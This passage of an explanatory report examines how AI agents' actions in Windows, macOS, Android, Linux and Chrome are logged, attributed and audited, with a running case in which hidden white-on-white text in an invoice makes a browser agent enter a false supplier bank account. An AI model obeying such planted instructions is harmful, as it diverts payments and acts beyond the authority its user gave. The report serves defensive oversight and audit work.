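# Logging, Attributing and Auditing AI Actions Inside Operating Systems, Browsers and Other General-Purpose Software

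## Why AI actions are hard to see inside ordinary software

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or an organisation, its principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats the January 2025 release of OpenAI's Operator as a watershed. Operator was an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person does. Many agents are now built into browsers, operating systems or office programs. They often work through their user's account, so a record that once showed which program did something may show only the user.

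An activity log is a time-ordered record of actions, kept so that someone can reconstruct them later. Attribution links an action to the agent that took it and the principal it acted for, not just to the signed-in account. In an audit, someone other than the agent later checks what the agent did and whether it had permission. All of this is routine for ordinary programs, but it gets difficult when the agent and the person share one account, one browser and one network connection.

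### What gave a separate AI application away

Suppose a company runs an AI application on its own server, and the application updates records in another company's web service. The service's administrators can easily identify the application's actions, because it signs in under its own account and its requests come from the server's network address. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that the service issued to that one program, or an access token, a short-lived credential that states who may do what at the service. The application also keeps a log that records only its own actions.

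An AI agent working in a user's browser needs no separate sign-in, because the browser is already signed in as the user. When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request. The cookie maintains a session, the signed-in state that lets the site treat those requests as coming from the same user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains how an agent shares this session. A control program connects the AI model to the browser engine, which handles communication with websites. When the model requests a page, the engine fetches it and attaches the user's cookie, exactly as it would for the user. The model doesn't need to see the cookie. The site treats an agent that shares all of the user's cookies and passwords as the user, and one that shares none of them as another visitor. Sharing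 also makes the agent useful, since buying something through a shop's ordinary pages requires it to act under someone's identity.

An agent that uses the buttons a site built for people doesn't need an API key or access token. The service therefore never issues the agent a credential of its own, and has none to revoke if something goes wrong.

A request's network address may not show whether a person or an AI chose the action. The best-documented case is Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, because Amazon sued over its use in Amazon's shop. Comet runs on the customer's machine. According to the court's account, reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon, so requests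 reach Amazon from the customer's own connection whether the customer or the model chose the click.

The application's own log is split across several places. The model's provider may hold the screenshots and the model's replies, while the browser holds a list of pages visited and the web service holds a list of changes, organized by account.

Browsers and other programs identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a User-Agent string, but a program can set that text to anything. Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork points out that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave do much the same, with no AI involved, because some websites withhold features from browsers they do not recognise. A string that reads "Chrome" is therefore weak evidence of which browser is in use, and no evidence of whether a person or an AI chose the click.

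### Three arrangements

How much of this applies depends on where the agent runs. An agent leaves the most evidence when the provider runs its browser on the provider's own computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser of this kind, which has its own cookies and sessions, does not use the sign-ins on the user's device, and keeps working after the user shuts the computer. When a site requires a login, the task pauses and the user types the password into a form that the model cannot read. The agent then continues in the logged-in session, which later tasks can also use until it expires.

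Requests from this browser come from the provider's machines and carry a digital signature, a value made with a secret key that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a website can use the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT. The account is still the customer's, so a site that ignores the signature will record the action under the customer's name as before. A site that recognises the agent may also block it. OpenAI warns that a website can block the cloud browser while working normally in the person's own browser, which gives people a practical reason to choose an arrangement that shows the site less.

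That alternative is an agent in the user's own browser, using the user's session. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how ChatGPT can work in a person's regular Chrome, including on sites where the person has already signed in. Anthropic offers the same for its Claude models through a Chrome extension, and Google has built a similar agent, called "auto browse", into Chrome itself. A website receives the same user session whether the agent is an extension or built in. Google presents this shared identity to employers as an advantage, because the agent's work falls under the access rules that already apply to the employee. OpenAI also had a separate browser for agents, Atlas, but scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved the agent functions into its ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

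An agent can also act across the whole device. On a Mac, OpenAI asks for Screen Recording permission so that the agent can see an application, and Accessibility permission so that it can click, type and navigate there. The agent can then edit a spreadsheet or change a setting in a program that has no connection to the web. Unless the operating system runs the agent under a separate account, each program receives the agent's clicks as the user's input, and there may be no browser history to check afterwards.

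Products mix these arrangements, sometimes within one task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini Spark, an agent that can work through the user's local Chrome, may switch to a remote browser if the user closes the laptop before the agent has finished. Anthropic's desktop app includes a browser separate from the user's own, but users can import cookies into it so that sites open already signed in. An investigator therefore has to establish which session an agent used for a particular action, because the product's name is not enough to identify it.

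### A changed bank account

Suppose an employee in a company's accounts department receives an invoice from a regular supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The employee opens the web accounting application, where they are still logged in from that morning, and asks the browser's built-in agent to update the supplier's bank details from the invoice. The invoice also contains an instruction for any AI system to enter a different account number, written in white text on a white background, which the employee cannot see but the model can read. The agent opens the supplier's record, types the account number from the hidden text and saves the change. The accounting application logs the time, the supplier, the old and new account numbers, and the employee's name.

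Some weeks later the supplier asks why nobody has paid. The log is equally consistent with several explanations. The employee may have typed a false number on purpose or misread a true one, a thief may have stolen the session, or an agent may have entered the false number based on text in a document.

Hidden text of this kind is a prompt injection, an attempt to steer a model through the material it reads. Google warns Chrome users that websites, emails and documents can carry it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) analyses browser agents as "confused deputies", a computer security term for programs that use authority granted by one party to act on a target named by another. Here, the agent uses the authority of the employee's session with an account number taken from the invoice. The accounting application receives both in one valid request, with nothing to show that they came from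 different people.

### The five questions

An investigator who opens this case has five things to find out.

1. Which account made the change?
2. Which program sent the request?
3. Which agent instance was it?
4. On whose instruction did it act?
5. Under what authority?

The accounting log is enough to answer the first question and, for the reasons above, perhaps half of the second, since it records that the request came from something that presented itself as Chrome.

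An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, tools and instructions. Instances matter because agents built on the same model can behave differently when they have different tools or prompts, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) observes. Learning that "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" changed the number would not help the company much. It needs to identify the run that read the invoice, because that run's inputs included the hidden text.

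The fourth question has two correct answers here, because the employee asked for an update and the author of the hidden text chose its content. Educated Guesswork adds that nothing in the design of such a browser prevents its vendor from sending it commands that no user asked for, to be carried out with the user's credentials. Traffic from the employee's computer shows where the request started but not who directed it.

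Authority is the hardest of the five. The employee had permission to edit supplier records and asked the agent to do so, but nobody authorised the agent to enter this number. Hossen tested a similar case, in which the user delegated some setup work in general terms and a web page supplied the address that would then receive the account's billing data. He counts such an action as unauthorised because the user approved the type of action but not the destination. Kolt draws on the law of agency, which governs how one person acts on behalf of another, and asks what limits a broad instruction implies and whether an agent may pass part of its task to others. A log can preserve the exact wording of the instruction, but someone still has to judge what it covered.

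Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reduce the inquiry to three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They judge that most deployed agent systems don't allow these questions to be answered with confidence. The list above divides up the third question because responsibility usually runs along a delegation chain, the ordered list of parties through which authority passed. In their example, the chain runs from user to agent to add-on skill to tool to service. Even an accurate record of the last link provides little information about the earlier ones.

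### What counts as an AI-initiated action

An AI-initiated action is an action with an outside effect, such as a click, file change, message, payment or call to a service, where an AI model made the last choice before that effect. Drafts and reasoning that stay on the screen are excluded. An action still counts if a person started the task, as the employee did in the case of the changed account number.

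The first case is a suggestion that the user accepts. The agent reads the invoice and displays a number beside the form, and the employee copies it in and presses Save. The action is the employee's because the employee made the last choice, even though the number is just as false. This result is a little uncomfortable. Chan and colleagues note that people already rely on some automated systems more than is warranted, and an employee who accepts every suggestion is hardly choosing. But a definition that included every accepted suggestion would also cover spelling correction, and most office work would count as AI-initiated. It is better to keep the definition narrow and log the suggestion as a separate event, since otherwise the log would not show the invoice's role.

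A step that the user approves without reading looks similar but is AI-initiated, because the model had already chosen the action and its details when the agent asked for approval. Google's safeguards for Gemini in Chrome show how small the difference can be. Google says that Gemini may ask the user to take over and complete some steps, such as finalising a financial transaction. For others, including submitting a web form, it aims to ask for confirmation and then proceed itself. The user performs the final act only in the first case, but the model may have filled in every field in both. Whether the user read the prompt matters for blame but not for the classification, and a log can show only that a click followed the prompt and how quickly.

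Whether a task scheduled weeks earlier is AI-initiated depends on whether it left a choice to a model. A standing order that pays a fixed sum on a fixed date involves no choice by a model when it runs. But if an employee told an agent in October to check each Monday for invoices with new bank details and update the records, a change in late November is AI-initiated, because the model chose the account number that Monday. The employee is still the principal, even if they are on holiday. A script that a model wrote in October and that now runs with no model involved is harder to classify. It is probably best treated as carrying out the model's earlier choice, unless a person reviewed it and decided to run it. In all these cases the date of the instruction matters as much as the date of the action, because the employee may since have moved to a department that has no reason to handle supplier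 records, while the session or schedule stayed active.

### Who needs the answers

The employer has the widest use for records of AI actions. It already knows who the employee is, but to decide whether to discipline someone, reset a password or switch off a feature, it must connect a named person to a particular run of an agent across many services. It can also set conditions in advance. Anthropic, for example, lets an organisation's administrators turn each of its two browser options on or off and restrict the sites on which Claude may act.

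The receiving service, here the company behind the accounting application, sees only the requests that reach it and must immediately decide whether to accept them. It needs to know that an agent is present, whose it is, and whom to contact, but has little need for the employee's conversation with the agent. Amazon argued in its complaint that agents should identify themselves so that it could protect its customers' accounts. Outsiders with no customer relationship are even worse off. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes affected parties who can observe the harm an agent does but cannot identify the account behind it.

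Users need evidence to defend themselves. Google tells them that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. American law has moved in a compatible direction on at least one point. On 4 August 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers under the main federal computer-crime statute. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court limited its holding to that statute, a similar Californian one and the facts before it, and left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). An employee whose name appears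 alone in the accounting log has good reason to want a second record that distinguishes the agent's clicks from human ones. The same employee may not want the employer to read that record, since a full account of the agent's day would also reveal most of what the employee did.

A regulator cares less about one supplier's missing payment than about whether the same hidden text worked at two hundred companies. To find out, it needs firms to keep comparable records for long enough. It also needs a way to trace a suspicious transaction to the company that operates the agent, which can then investigate or shut the agent down.

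### The 2024 visibility proposal

Chan and colleagues drew up an early plan for meeting these needs. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and proposed three measures. An agent identifier would accompany an agent's outputs and show that an agent, or which agent, was involved. On a request to a service, the identifier could be a header, a labelled field sent with the request. Real-time monitoring would check an agent's behaviour and could pause an action, without necessarily storing anything. Both the deployer (the company that operates the agent and serves it to users) and the services the agent calls would keep activity logs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for study rather than immediate adoption, and warned about privacy.

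The plan assumes that deployers run the agent and can see all its inputs and outputs. An agent in the user's browser only partly meets that assumption. The provider typically receives the page and returns the instruction, but the request to the website leaves from the user's machine, mixed in with the user's own requests, and any identifier would have to be added on that machine. If the model also ran there, which Educated Guesswork considers quite feasible for a less powerful model, the provider might see nothing. Chan and colleagues discussed agents that people run on their own hardware separately, as a harder problem. In the supplier case, with a hosted model, the evidence probably exists for a time. The provider may hold the invoice with its hidden sentence, and the accounting company holds the changed number, but the two records share no identifier.

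## How operating systems separate an agent's actions from the user's

The employee's computer keeps its own records, separate from those of the model's provider and the accounting company. These records could show whether the employee or the agent changed the account number, but only if the operating system runs the agent under a different name from the employee's, which it ordinarily doesn't.

### How a name gets into an event record

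When the employee signs in to Windows, the system creates a security token, an internal record of the account's identity and rights. (This is different from the access tokens that web services issue.) Windows attaches the token to the desktop, and each program the employee opens from the desktop receives a copy. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares its token with the file's access control list, which lists the accounts that may read or change the file. If an administrator has turned on auditing for that file, Windows also writes an event record with the time, the account in the token, an identifier for that sign-in, and the process (the running copy of the program) that made the attempt.

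When an employee starts an agent, Windows gives it the same token it would give a spreadsheet program. The token lets the agent open the employee's files, but it also leads Windows to log the agent's actions under the employee's name.

The process field sometimes helps distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. If the agent is a separate program and deletes a file itself, the record shows the agent's program beside the employee's name. If the agent runs a command, Windows can record that the agent's process started the command's process. But an agent built into a browser may appear under the same program name as the employee's browsing. And when an agent clicks Save in a spreadsheet the employee opened, the spreadsheet program writes the file, so the record shows the spreadsheet program and the employee.

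Many Windows machines record less than this, because an administrator has to turn on auditing of file access and new processes. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (November 2025) announced that Windows would include the functions of Sysmon, a monitoring tool that security teams use to get more detailed event records. More detail about the process doesn't change which account the event is recorded under, though.

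### A second account for the agent

Microsoft's first answer was to give the agent an account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), published that October, introduced an experimental version of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs and works on local files. It works like this:

1. An administrator turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features".
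2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, without administrator rights.
3. Windows opens an agent workspace, which is a second Windows session with its own desktop, running beside the employee's. (A Windows session is a signed-in desktop with its programs, and has no connection with a website's cookies.)
4. Programs that the agent starts in the workspace run under the agent's account.
5. The employee shares files with that account much as they would with a colleague who used the same computer.

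If Copilot Actions renames a file in an employee's Documents folder, the event record for the change carries the agent's account name. In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an "Agent ID", distinct from the user's ID, and said it would make every action of the agent auditable. Microsoft planned for administrators to use their existing account and event-log tools, so an investigator could search the log for the agent's account as for any other.

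Windows treats the agent as a separate user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes two known issues with Copilot Actions. A user who shuts down the computer during a conversation may see a warning that someone else is still using it, and some company machines keep the agent account's profile folder after the conversation ends. Until Microsoft fixes the second issue, the leftover folder is unintended evidence that an agent ran on the machine.

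An investigator can tell from the account that the action came from the agent's side of the machine and, since each agent has its own account, which agent it was. The account doesn't identify the instance, so two tasks on the same day could appear under one account name, and the investigator would have to separate them by sign-in or by time. The account also doesn't contain the employee's instruction.

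A separate account can also produce the opposite error, attributing the user's actions to the agent. Microsoft lets the user take over from Copilot Actions inside the workspace, where programs run under the agent's account. If the user takes over and types a number, an ordinary event record would presumably attribute the result to the agent. An investigator would need a record of each handover to know who was typing.

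In November 2025, Microsoft added a second route, agent connectors, which let an agent call a function in a program or in Windows itself instead of clicking, for example to organise files or change a system setting. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to tools. The calls pass through a proxy, an intermediate program in Windows that checks consent and supports auditing. A connector call is much easier to log than a click because it includes the function's name and the values the agent supplied, whereas a click is only a position on a screen. Agents can use this route only with programs whose developers have built a connector.

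The workspace was in private preview when Microsoft announced Agent ID, and documentation from December 2025 describes it as a feature for Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. The setting was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

### Two kinds of container

In June 2026 Microsoft extended the design to agents from other companies. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for running an agent, or code an agent has written, inside a container. A container is a restricted environment with a policy that lists the files and network destinations the agent may use. The operating system enforces the policy, so the agent cannot give itself more access.

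*Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October announcement, gives the example of a developer asking a coding agent to update a website. The agent may change the site's files and read the production server's configuration, but it may not change that configuration, even if doing so would be the fastest way to finish. This containment limits what the agent can do, but whether the records also show that an agent took an action depends on the kind of container the developer chose.

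Process isolation puts a boundary around one process within the user's own environment. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* confirms that the agent stays in the same user session, with its access restricted by policy. On Windows, this method builds on AppContainer, an older mechanism that keeps the user's identity in the security token and adds an identifier for the container. Event records therefore still show the employee's account. An investigator could pick out the contained process from the extra identifier in a detailed log, but not from the account alone. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is quick and light, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent was one of the first to use it. In the June preview, users turned it on with a command in each Copilot session, and it covered the shell commands that Copilot started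 (GitHub, 2026).

Session isolation runs the agent in a separate Windows session under its own account. The agent cannot access the employee's desktop, clipboard or input devices. Windows gives it either a local identity, specific to that computer, or one from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts. Windows attributes all activity in the session to that identity. An Entra identity is more useful in an investigation that covers several machines, because the organisation's other systems can recognise it.

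Session isolation is better than process isolation for attribution, but less finished. Microsoft recommended it for agents that need their own desktop, yet said the first release would support only non-interactive sessions. In August 2026, a copy of Microsoft's project documentation still listed session isolation as experimental and requiring an Insider Preview build of Windows. In the same documentation, Microsoft warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. A program that escapes from process isolation into the user's environment can act with the user's ordinary rights, so its later actions may look like the user's in the records.

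Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October and released the first stable version the next day, according to the technical notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. None of the underlying isolation methods changed when Microsoft removed the warning, according to the notes, which advise treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents for now. In its October announcement, Microsoft called MXC generally available but said only that Windows would "soon" enable Entra to help distinguish agent activity from user activity.

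That future feature seems to be aimed at the most common case, an agent that stays in the user's session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent of this kind whose processes and tokens "can be tagged for attribution". A tag would mark the activity as the agent's while the agent kept running under the employee's account. This is probably more realistic than a second account for agents that need to share the employee's open programs and sign-ins to be useful. But "can be tagged" describes only a capability, so an investigator still needs to find out whether the tag was present on the day in question and whether the log kept it.

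| Arrangement on Windows | Account in the device's records | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's session, no container | The user's | The ordinary case |
| Copilot Actions in an agent workspace | The agent's | Off by default; Insider preview as of December 2025 |
| MXC process isolation | The user's, with a container identifier in the token | Stable release October 2026; each developer must adopt it |
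| MXC session isolation | The agent's, local or Entra | Experimental in August 2026; needed an Insider build |
| Entra distinguishing an agent in the user's session | The user's, with the agent's activity marked | "Soon" as of October 2026 |

### The audit log that Microsoft described

Microsoft aims to do more than give agents separate names. *Experimental Agentic Features* includes the principle that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and that Windows should be able to verify those activities with a tamper-evident audit log, meaning that later changes to it can be detected. An agent's own log can explain what the agent was trying to do, but it may be wrong or incomplete. An auditor could check it against a log that Windows keeps independently.

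Microsoft's document also lists "non-repudiation" as a goal. In computer security, this usually means that someone cannot credibly deny an action they took, which requires evidence strong enough to convince a third party. Microsoft's definition requires only that an agent's actions be observable and distinguishable from a user's. Giving the agent a separate account can meet this definition but not the usual one, because an administrator who controls the machine may be able to alter its records.

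Microsoft has released something closer to the modest version. Its plan for agent accounts relied on the existing event log. The June 2026 announcement of MXC offers "full auditability" for session isolation but doesn't mention a tamper-evident log. The August documentation lists debug logging and event tracing, which are tools for finding faults. According to the technical notes, MXC's audit mode records which files and resources a trusted program uses so that a developer can write a policy for it, and turns the sandbox off for that run. MXC can also send telemetry to Microsoft, but this is off by default, and none of these features is a protected history of what an agent did.

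One of Microsoft's principles is also in some tension with the needs of employers. Under it, only the owner an agent acts for, not an administrator, should have special access to the agent. This protects the employee from a colleague who might use the agent to reach private files. But a company's investigator is usually an administrator or relies on one, and will want to see the agent's activity even if the employee objects. The investigator could be allowed to read the agent's log but not direct the agent, though Microsoft's wording leaves unclear whether the principle permits this.

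### What managed machines add

Companies that manage their employees' computers can get more. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for overseeing AI agents, came out of preview in May 2026. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Agent 365 Platform Goes Out of Preview*, it could find agents on Windows computers through Defender, Microsoft's security software, and Intune, its device-management service, starting with OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines. By November, Microsoft (2026) had announced controls that let a security team restrict a risky agent without restricting the employee's access. These controls need some way to tell the agent from the employee, so their wider use would be a good sign for attribution too.

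Most of the device-management features act earlier, by controlling which agents may run. In its Intune announcement that month, Microsoft (2026) introduced a public preview of a policy that marks a Windows computer as noncompliant if it runs an agent the organization has not approved. The policy can then block the computer from the organization's resources. Administrators identify the unwanted software by its installer's product code. This method is poorly suited to built-in agents, since an agent inside an approved browser is installed with the browser and may have no product code of its own. An inventory of installed agents is also weak evidence that an agent took a particular action, since an installed agent may have been idle.

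Intune policies for MXC set which files and network destinations a container may use. They were not yet available when *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) covered the October release, but were rolling out for supported agents by mid-November. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) found nearly all of November's Intune announcements in preview or private preview. Burgerhout reads them as a sign of Microsoft's direction, not as features to put in a rollout plan. A home user or small firm without these services depends on whatever Windows records by default.

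### Macs, phones and Linux

macOS attributes events in broadly the same way as Windows, by account and process. An agent that works through the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions runs as the user. The system's settings list the programs that hold each permission, which shows that an agent could have clicked in another program but not that it did. MXC also runs on the Mac, where it uses Apple's Seatbelt sandbox. That restricts a process and doesn't give it a separate account, and the August documentation lists no counterpart on the Mac to the Windows session container.

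Apple also offers a way to act in apps without clicking. Through App Intents, a framework introduced in 2022 for iPhones, iPads and Macs, developers declare actions that the system can call, such as creating a note or sending a payment. The app's own code carries out the action under whatever account the user has signed in to. Siri can call these actions, but so can a shortcut the user built or a search result the user tapped, so a call alone is not evidence that a model chose the action. If the developer wants a lasting history of the calls, the app has to record it. On the iPhone, Apple's app sandbox has traditionally prevented one company's app from clicking inside another's. This rules out agents that work by clicking in other companies' apps, and so removes the hardest attribution problem.

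Android starts from a better position because it assigns each app its own user ID, even though one person uses them all. The system can therefore distinguish an assistant from a shopping app without any special feature for agents. AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025, builds on this. An app offers functions that an authorised assistant can call, and Android passes the calling app's name with the request, so the receiving app can log that the assistant called it. The log entry does not show that a model made the choice, because the same assistant may also call a function when the user presses a button. It is still more than App Intents offered when it was introduced.

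Android's app IDs don't separate an agent's actions from the user's when the agent controls the screen. Through an accessibility service, a feature originally meant to help people with disabilities, the agent can read another app's display and press its buttons. That app then acts under its own ID, and its request to a website looks the same as if the user had tapped the button.

Linux has several components that developers can combine into an agent sandbox, but no standard way to combine them. InfoQ (2026) describes Guardian Shell, a project that starts each agent in its own control group, a kernel feature for managing a set of processes together. It applies a policy to each agent from within the kernel, without changing the agent's code. Because the kernel can associate the whole group with one agent, this design could also help attribute actions to the agent even when it runs under the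 user's account. InfoQ concludes that no platform's security model for agents is dominant yet. An investigator with a mixed set of machines will therefore find different evidence on each.

### Where the separation ends

An operating system's account names apply only inside the machine. Suppose an agent opens a browser under its own Windows account, and an employee types their password for an accounting service into it. The service starts a web session for the employee. If the agent then makes a change in that session, the device attributes the browser to the agent, and the service attributes the change to the employee. Both records are correct by their own rules, but the web request doesn't include the Windows account name. To identify the agent as well, the service must accept a credential that names both the agent and the employee.

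Simulated input also limits how well an operating system can separate an agent's actions from the user's. Windows marks mouse and keyboard events that software has injected, and a program can read the mark if it intercepts the input at a low level. But on-screen keyboards and macro programs also inject input, so the mark doesn't show that an AI model produced the event. Most programs never check the mark, and the ordinary event log doesn't keep it. A browser's built-in agent may not use the operating system's input, since the browser can deliver a click to the page internally. In that case, only the browser can record whether the agent or the user clicked.

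Running an agent on a different computer separates its actions from the user's about as cleanly as possible. Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent a PC in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft says all actions there are audited and attributed. When the task ends, the service destroys the credentials, resets the PC and finalises the audit logs. The reset also removes whatever was on the machine, so any later investigation depends on what the logs captured.

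### What the device would record in the supplier case

In the case described, the browser's built-in agent worked in the employee's own session. With auditing on, the computer would record that the employee signed in that morning and that the browser started under their account. It might also record a connection from the browser to the accounting service, though perhaps not at the moment of the change, because browsers often reuse open connections. It would not record the new bank details, which the accounting company stored on its own server. These records would be the same if the employee had typed the number. Process isolation would at best add a tag to the browser's activity, and only if the browser's maker had adopted it for the agent.

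Now suppose the employee had given the job to an agent in a separate workspace. The agent's account would not normally have the employee's browser cookies, so someone would first have to sign in to the accounting service there. The device log might then show the agent's session opening at 10:36, a browser starting under the agent's account at 10:37, and a connection to the accounting service at 10:38. The accounting log records the employee as changing the supplier's details at 10:42. If the device log shows no other connection to the service around that time, the agent probably made the change, unless the employee took over the workspace and typed the number.

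Both logs would still lack the cause, because Windows would not have recorded what the employee asked for, what the model read or why it chose that number. The best remaining evidence on the computer may be the invoice itself, since anyone who selects all its text will find the white sentence. If the employee saved the invoice in the Downloads folder and the company had turned on file auditing there, the log could also show the agent's account opening it at 10:40.

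## What browsers record when an agent uses the user's session

The browser is better placed than the operating system or the website to distinguish an agent's clicks from its user's, because it carries out both. Whether an investigator can tell them apart later depends on what the browser stores and who can read it.

### How a click becomes a request

A built-in browser agent works in a loop. In the supplier case it would go roughly like this:

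1. The browser collects the contents of the current page, typically its text, its buttons and fields, and perhaps a screenshot. It sends them to the model with the employee's request.
2. The model replies with an action, such as typing digits into the field for the account number.
3. The browser checks the action against its own rules and may stop to ask the employee.
4. The browser performs the action in the tab.
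5. When the action is a click on Save, the page's code puts the supplier's identifier and the new account number into a request. The browser attaches the employee's session cookie and sends it.
6. The browser gives the model the changed page, and the model chooses another action or ends the task.

The accounting service receives only the request in step 5. The page's own code built that request, so the fields, cookie and network address are the same as they would be for the employee. A web page can test whether a script faked a click, but a click delivered by the browser itself normally passes. A site can also look for unusual typing speed, which the agent may show, but the request has no field for who chose the account number.

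Device Bound Session Credentials, a newer protection, tie a web session to one device, which makes a stolen cookie much harder to use on another machine. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a gradual release on Windows from Chrome 145 and on Macs from Chrome 147. If the accounting service had adopted the feature, an investigator could largely discount the possibility that a thief was working from another computer. The feature wouldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, because they share a browser and a device.

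### What auto browse shows its user

Google first offered Chrome's auto browse to subscribers on its most expensive AI plans. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google extended it to the AI Plus plan in the United States and India in December 2026. The user describes a task, reviews Gemini's plan and clicks Start Task. An icon then marks the tab where Gemini is working.

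As it works, the agent writes a work log in that tab. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for Google's business customers, Berschadski (2026) describes the log as the agent's "exact logic", displayed so that an employee can step in at any moment. That description probably overstates what the log shows, because a model's explanation of a step doesn't always give its actual cause. In the supplier case, the log might contain "entering the account number from the invoice", which would be true but wouldn't reveal the problem. Google also presents the log as a way to supervise a task in progress, not as an archive, so it may not be available to an investigator weeks later.

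Chrome's browsing history lasts longer, and in it Google puts a Gemini icon beside the sites the agent visited. Berschadski adds that pages the agent opened in the background are tagged too. This is the clearest mark of an agent in any of Chrome's records, but it applies to pages, not actions. A history entry gives a page's address, title and time, but not what anyone typed there. Many web applications save a form without opening a new page, so the change may leave no entry. The user can also click "Take over task", fill in a field and hand the task back, and the page will still carry the agent's icon.

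Google has tested a Gemini history tab in Chrome that is closer to an action log. It records actions such as file downloads and password fills, according to Cubbins's August report, *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* (2026). A logged password fill would be good evidence that the agent had signed in to a site. The reported examples don't include typing a number into a form, though, and Google may change the feature before releasing it.

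The employee's instruction is in Gemini Apps Activity, where users can review their chats with Gemini in Chrome. An investigator should start there to learn what the employee asked for, since the browsing history doesn't contain it.

Tasks that begin in Gemini Spark can leave records in two browsers. In *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, Sood (2026) reported in July that Spark could, with permission, use the signed-in accounts and saved credentials in a person's own Chrome. Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark connects on a device, and Spark asks for confirmation before each browsing task. If the user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Spark may look for another way to finish, including a remote browser whose data Google stores separately. The task may therefore continue after the local history ends.

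### Where auto browse stops for a person

Gemini may hand the task to the user for steps like accepting terms of service or creating an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. It also needs permission to sign in through Google Password Manager, which doesn't share the password with it. Chrome's settings list the sites where the user has given this permission. The list is evidence of standing permission but not of any particular sign-in, and the user can remove entries.

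Berschadski says Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, but Google warns on its help page that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. Investigators should rely on the help page. If the agent saved a new account number, Chrome probably asked the employee to confirm it, but the saved change alone doesn't prove that the employee agreed.

Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares the metadata of a proposed action with the user's original goal and can veto the action. It might well have approved the false number, because the employee's goal was to change the supplier's bank details and the agent was doing that. A history of vetoes would help a security team find attempted hijackings, but Berschadski doesn't mention one for administrators.

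### Whether employees have the feature

In spring 2026, Google's pages were inconsistent about whether people with company-managed accounts could use auto browse. The 31 March release notes described it as available to some non-enterprise users. On 22 April, Still and Berschadski (2026) announced it in *New ways to navigate the AI era* for eligible US users of Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, and said that employers could turn it on by policy. In late May, Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, still described auto browse as "not currently available for managed users".

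Berschadski's August post treats auto browse as something employees already use. The help page probably hadn't been updated for the April launch, or its "managed users" may have meant a wider group than the eligible US accounts. Some employees have probably been able to use auto browse since April, but a company account alone doesn't show that its holder could use it, so the investigator needs to check the settings that applied to the employee on the day in question.

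Those settings are Chrome policies. GeminiActOnWebSettings controls the feature, and two related policies list the sites where Gemini may or may not act. These policies can help an investigator rule the agent out. If the company had blocked the accounting site, auto browse should not have been able to edit the supplier's record there, and the investigator can turn to the employee or another agent. A changed setting usually takes effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, so the investigator also needs to know when the site was blocked.

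### What an administrator can retrieve

The tagged history is meant for the employee. To review activity across the company, an administrator uses Chrome log events, which are reports that managed browsers send to Google's Admin console. Someone first has to turn on event reporting and choose what to collect. Google's *Manage Chrome Enterprise reporting connectors* lists malware transfers, password reuse and visits to unsafe sites as examples of the default events.

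As of May 2026, agent actions were not a distinct event type in this log. Google's *Chrome log events* lists events for page visits, sign-ins, file transfers, extension installations and browser crashes, among others, but none for an action by Gemini. Four of the fields look as though they might identify an agent:

- **Agents** lists security software from the company CrowdStrike on the device, and has nothing to do with AI agents.
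- **User agent** holds the browser's User-Agent string, which names the browser and not whoever chose the action.
- **Actor application name** identifies an application that performed an action, and its details include whether the application was impersonating a user. Google fills it in for third-party applications and some of its own, such as Gmail. A built-in agent clicking in the employee's session has no obvious reason to appear there as a separate application.
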